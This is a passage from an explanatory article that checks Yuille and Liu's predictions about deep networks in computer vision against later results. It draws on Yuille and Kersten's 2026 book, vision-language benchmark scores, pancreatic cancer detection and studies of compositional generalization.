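By 2026, Yuille was writing about the role of data in a noticeably different way. He wrote *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) with Dan Kersten, a vision scientist with whom he had published on analysis by synthesis in 2006. It introduces the field through Bayes decision theory, a mathematical account of how to choose well under uncertainty. Yuille and Kersten return to the central question of the 2018 essay, but they do not cite the essay or present their views as a revision of it.

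In this theory, a vision system is a decision rule α that takes an image *I* and gives an answer α(*I*). If the true scene is *S*, the loss *L*(*S*, α(*I*)) measures how bad that answer is. The best rule has the lowest risk, which is the average loss over all images and scenes, weighted by how probable they are:

R(α) = Σ over *I* and *S* of *L*(*S*, α(*I*)) P(*S*, *I*)

Nobody knows these probabilities for the real world, so engineers minimise the average loss on a set of examples instead. A Deep Net is a large family of rules, one for each setting of its weights, and training searches the family for a rule with a low average loss.

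For a given image, the best answer depends only on the loss and on P(*S*|*I*), the probability of each scene given the image. A network that learns P(*S*|*I*) well enough therefore does not need separate models of how scenes produce images, P(*I*|*S*), and which scenes are likely, P(*S*). Yuille and Kersten give two reasons for modelling them anyway. When data are limited, they may be easier to specify than P(*S*|*I*) is to learn. They can also make it easier to transfer a system to new surroundings. Yuille and others had shown this in 2003 with an edge detector that learned from pictures of house interiors and then worked well on pictures of the countryside.

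Both reasons weaken with enough data, and Yuille and Kersten think some tasks may have reached that point. They discuss foundation models, networks trained once on very large datasets and then used for many tasks. These reduce the need for manual labels. Some learn from unlabelled images. Segment Anything, which outlines objects, learned partly from labels that a network proposed and people corrected. Depth Anything, which estimates distances from a single picture, used simulated images. Yuille and Kersten write that such models suggest some visual tasks have a "critical size" of dataset, beyond which "the algorithms work on almost all real-world images".

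This is a substantial concession, because no dataset of realistic size covers more than a tiny fraction of the essay's 10³⁹ images. If networks nevertheless work on almost all real images, they must be generalising to combinations they have not seen, and the size of that number is no longer a reason to expect them to fail on those tasks. Yuille and Kersten add that the models suggest "there is no need for priors and likelihoods", the Bayesian names for P(*S*) and P(*I*|*S*).

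They also do not rely on the essay's suggestion that Deep Nets able to do this would need a new name. They treat transformers, the design behind many of the newer models, as neural networks. They write that transformers share some attractive properties of the grammatical approach to images but are simpler to implement.

However, Yuille and Kersten restrict the concession to "some visual tasks", and the foundation models they discuss in detail learn general features, outline objects or estimate depth. The essay had expected the worst problems in videos of people interacting with the world, which is a much harder case. Yuille and Kersten do not say how large the critical size is or how anyone could recognise it in advance. "Almost all" also still allows the rare disasters that worried Yuille and Liu. A network that fails on one image in a million works on almost all of them, but a camera recording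 30 images a second produces a million in about nine hours.

Yuille and Kersten also keep the Bayesian programme, but their main argument for it has changed. They say that vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, perform "amazingly well" but are black boxes with "uninterpretable failure modes and hallucinations". They conjecture that Bayesian models will be necessary for responsible AI, by which they mean systems that people can control, with understandable failures and guarantees of performance. Yuille and Liu had already made a similar point as a secondary argument in January 2019, when they suspected that progress in AI would require interpretable models, partly for debugging and safety guarantees.

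This claim is harder to test, because nobody can tell from a benchmark score whether a system is responsible. Yuille and Kersten offer it as a conjecture and report no experiment in which a Bayesian system gave better guarantees than a network. They are optimistic about building such systems partly because they think diffusion models, which generate realistic images, and computer graphics could together supply the probabilities that Bayesian vision needs. In 2019, Yuille and Liu had found the image generators of the time disappointing for this purpose. But diffusion models are themselves large neural networks, so a Bayesian system that depended on one could be just as hard to inspect.

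## Which of its predictions did later results bear out?

Yuille and Liu made six claims that can be checked against later results. Those results have supported their warnings about testing but largely undercut their complaints about what Deep Nets could not yet do. Their central claim, about new combinations, is the hardest to settle.

### One network per task, and the need for labels

In January 2019, the exceptional networks Yuille and Liu mentioned could do up to four tasks. By late 2026, one vision-language model could do far more. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same 544 questions, 316 of them with a picture. The models had to count objects, name colours, read handwriting, follow drawn arrows, read charts and tell which object was in front of another. They had no worked examples, no retraining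 between tasks and no outside tools. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

However, the answers were all text. A model that can say which mug is behind another might still be unable to trace the mug's outline or measure its distance. In 2026, Yuille and Kersten still point to specialised networks for those jobs, such as Segment Anything and Depth Anything. But nobody needs a new network for every kind of question about a picture.

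Yuille and Liu also wrote that almost all Deep Nets needed annotated data "for training and testing". This is out of date for training. DINO, a family of networks that produce general-purpose features, learns from images without labels, and CLIP learns from captions that already accompany images on the web. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* freezes the weights of such networks and trains only a small classifier on top of them to recognise properties such as colour or shape. That still takes some labels, but far fewer than training a whole network.

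Testing still requires people to supply or check the right answers. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions and dropped those that fewer than three got right. They then audited the remaining 251 and their variants, and threw out another 115 for faults such as ambiguous pictures or wrong reference answers.

### Abstract puzzles and generated images

Yuille and Liu were not surprised that the standard Deep Nets of their time did poorly on IQ-test puzzles. The best-known puzzles of this kind are now the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples made of coloured grids. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra published in November 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, where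 the player must discover the rules of small games, it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

These scores are strong evidence about reasoning but weak evidence about vision. ARC Prize has usually given language models the grids as text, with a number for each cell's colour, so the models don't have to find shapes in an image. The networks that Yuille and Liu discussed worked from images.

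Kelly and colleagues also found that reducing how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering hurt its performance much more on mathematical and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. They measured how often it got every question in a group of similar questions right. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, where longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule, the score dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks, where longer reasoning does little if the model has misread the picture, the score dropped only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

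Yuille and Liu saw the puzzle failures as a reason to build explicit structure into networks. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is explicit in a sense. But they learned to do this, and nobody programmed the rules of the puzzles into them. The 2019 result is therefore out of date, and so is the lesson Yuille and Liu drew from it, at least for puzzles in text.

In the same version, they called image generators "disappointing", which is also out of date as a judgement of quality. Google's Gemini generated most of the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*, and people understood them well enough to answer 84% of the candidate visual questions correctly.

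### Medical imaging

Yuille and Liu gave the pancreas as their example of a promising medical task, and the main doubt was whether a network would work on scans from other hospitals. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, which Yuille co-authored. They trained a network called PANDA on scans of 3,208 patients from one centre, then tested it on scans of 6,239 patients from ten centres.

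Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with a lesion than to a random patient without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PANDA scored between 0.986 and 0.996. It also beat the average radiologist at identifying the most common pancreatic cancer, by 34.1% in sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and 6.3% in specificity (the share of patients without the cancer who are correctly cleared). The scans were made without contrast dye, which makes pancreatic tumours hard for people to see, so the comparison favoured the network.

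In a further test on 20,530 consecutive patients, PANDA had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for lesions. At that specificity, about 100 of every 100,000 healthy people would still get a false alarm, which matters for a cancer this rare. But a network trained at one centre worked at others, and the prediction was right for the essay's example.

### Easy questions and unreliable answers

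*Humanity's First Exam* is also a good test of Yuille and Liu's warning about benchmark scores, because Kelly and colleagues designed it to find failures that don't show up in an average.

They wrote questions that people should find easy, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill, and again kept only those that some model got wrong. The final test has 136 groups of four questions. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not chosen to be hard for those models in particular.

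Each model answered each question six times. If it was right *c* times, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* correct answers. This is 1 for six correct answers, but only 5/15, or a third, for five. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions in a group, so one slip in 24 answers cuts the group's score from 1 to a third. The table compares this consistency score with ordinary accuracy for the five best models.

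| Model | Correct on a single try | Consistency, all tasks | Mathematical and symbolic | Spatial | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 73.1% | 69.9% |

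The five models average 85.8% for consistency. Some drop from the single-try scores is expected, since getting sixteen answers right is harder than getting one right. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models do much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

Yuille and Liu were worried about this kind of clustering. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants combined. The models could evidently do this kind of task, but something about one variant made most of them fail. Similarly, the sofa detector worked from one camera position and failed from another. A benchmark with only the three easier variants would have missed the problem.

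Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception; a second model attributed 72%. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle although an important detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. These mistakes resemble that of the network that labelled a monkey as a person because the monkey was holding a guitar.

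But many of the mistakes are much milder than that one. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. The error rates also don't apply to everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed.

The comparison with people is more complicated than Yuille and Liu suggested. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly, so the best models are now more accurate on a single try. Nobody measured how consistent people are across repeated tries and variants. But people and models find different kinds of questions hard. On the wider set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones (84%) and worst on the mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). On the original questions in the final test, the 18 models averaged 98% on the mathematical and symbolic ones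 and 83% on the visual ones.

The spatial scores are only a rough guide to performance on unusual viewpoints, because Kelly and colleagues, unlike Qiu and Yuille with the sofa, did not move a camera around an object in a controlled way. Adversarial examples can still mislead Deep Nets, though they rarely arise by accident. Yuille and Kersten write in 2026 that algorithms generally "struggle to generalize" to data from a source that differs significantly from their training data. The warning about benchmarks has held up well, even though the failures have become rarer and less absurd.

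### More images or more combinations?

"Big data is not enough" is ambiguous, because a dataset can grow by adding more pictures of the same combinations or by adding new combinations. The experiments in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* test these separately. Suppose objects come in *n* colours and *n* shapes. The network is trained on pictures in which each colour appears with only *k* of the shapes, and each shape with only *k* of the colours. It then has to name the colour and shape of objects in the remaining combinations. The researchers mostly used ResNet-50, a standard Deep Net from 2015, and trained it from scratch on simple pictures of single objects.

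Each property had three values, and each value was paired with two values of the other property, so the networks were trained on six of the nine possible combinations. They were nearly perfect on those six, but on the other three their accuracy at recognising coloured digits dropped by about 78%, to roughly 22%. That is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits, which suggests that the networks had learned to treat the colour as evidence against the correct digit.

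Quadrupling the number of training images hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This is the most direct support for the slogan, but the test was very harsh, because each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other in training. If every red object is a square and every square is red, the pictures don't show whether the label "red" refers to color or shape. More pictures of red squares would not help, and a person who did not know the word would also have to guess.

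Adding combinations worked much better. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. Those that had seen between 25% and 75% got 60–80% right, and most of those that had seen more than 75% scored above 90%. Yuille and Liu would be right if Deep Nets always had to see three quarters of the combinations, because no dataset could contain that many of the ways 13 properties can combine.

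However, the researchers also looked at how the networks represented the pictures internally, as lists of numbers called vectors. In the networks that had seen the most combinations, the vector for a red square was close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". When this holds exactly, a network can handle combinations it has never seen, because

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

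The paper proves that two combinations per value are then enough for a simple classifier to get all the others right, if the vectors are sufficiently independent. With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, that is 2,000 combinations out of a million.

The experiments show that Deep Nets can separate visual properties in this way, which Yuille and Liu had left open. They also make it hard to argue that this requires a new kind of network, since ResNet-50 was already standard when the essay first appeared and nobody built the additive structure into it. But the pictures were simple and the networks had to name only two properties, so the experiments do not show that the same thing happens with images of crowded streets.

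Networks trained on large collections of real images seem partly able to handle unseen combinations of properties such as colour and shape. The researchers gave CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, only two combinations per value and assumed that the models' features were additive. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one property. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes, but neither was perfect. In a separate test, all the pretrained networks handled unseen combinations better than a network trained from scratch, and improved further when they saw more combinations.

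An earlier result was less encouraging about the cost. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that connect images with text. They compared how often a concept appeared in the training data with how well the models handled it later. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples, *N*:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log *N*

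Each tenfold increase in examples therefore yields roughly the same gain, so steady improvement requires exponentially more data. An early version of the essay warned of "potentially exponential amounts of data". But Udandarao and colleagues counted how often single concepts appeared, whereas Yuille and Liu's argument is about combinations.

Neither study covers the vision-language models of late 2026. The developers of these models do not publish the full training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model that correctly describes an odd scene has generalised or was trained on something similar. Yuille's 2026 concession that some tasks may need only a "critical size" of dataset fits the evidence that networks can learn to combine familiar elements in new ways. No one yet knows how varied the training data must be for this to work in realistic scenes.

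### The six judgements

| Claim | Version | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Nets do one task each and need annotated data | January 2019 | Overtaken, though testing still needs human-checked answers |
| They generalise poorly on abstract visual puzzles | January 2019 | Overtaken for puzzles given as text; less clear for pictures |
| Image generators are disappointing | January 2019 | Overtaken in quality |
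| Deep Nets will succeed in medical imaging | January 2019 | Borne out for pancreatic lesions on CT scans |
| Good benchmark scores hide serious weaknesses | January 2019 and journal | Borne out, with rarer and milder failures |
| Big data is not enough for the combinatorial explosion | Journal | Mixed: more of the same data helps little, but varied data can teach networks to recombine |
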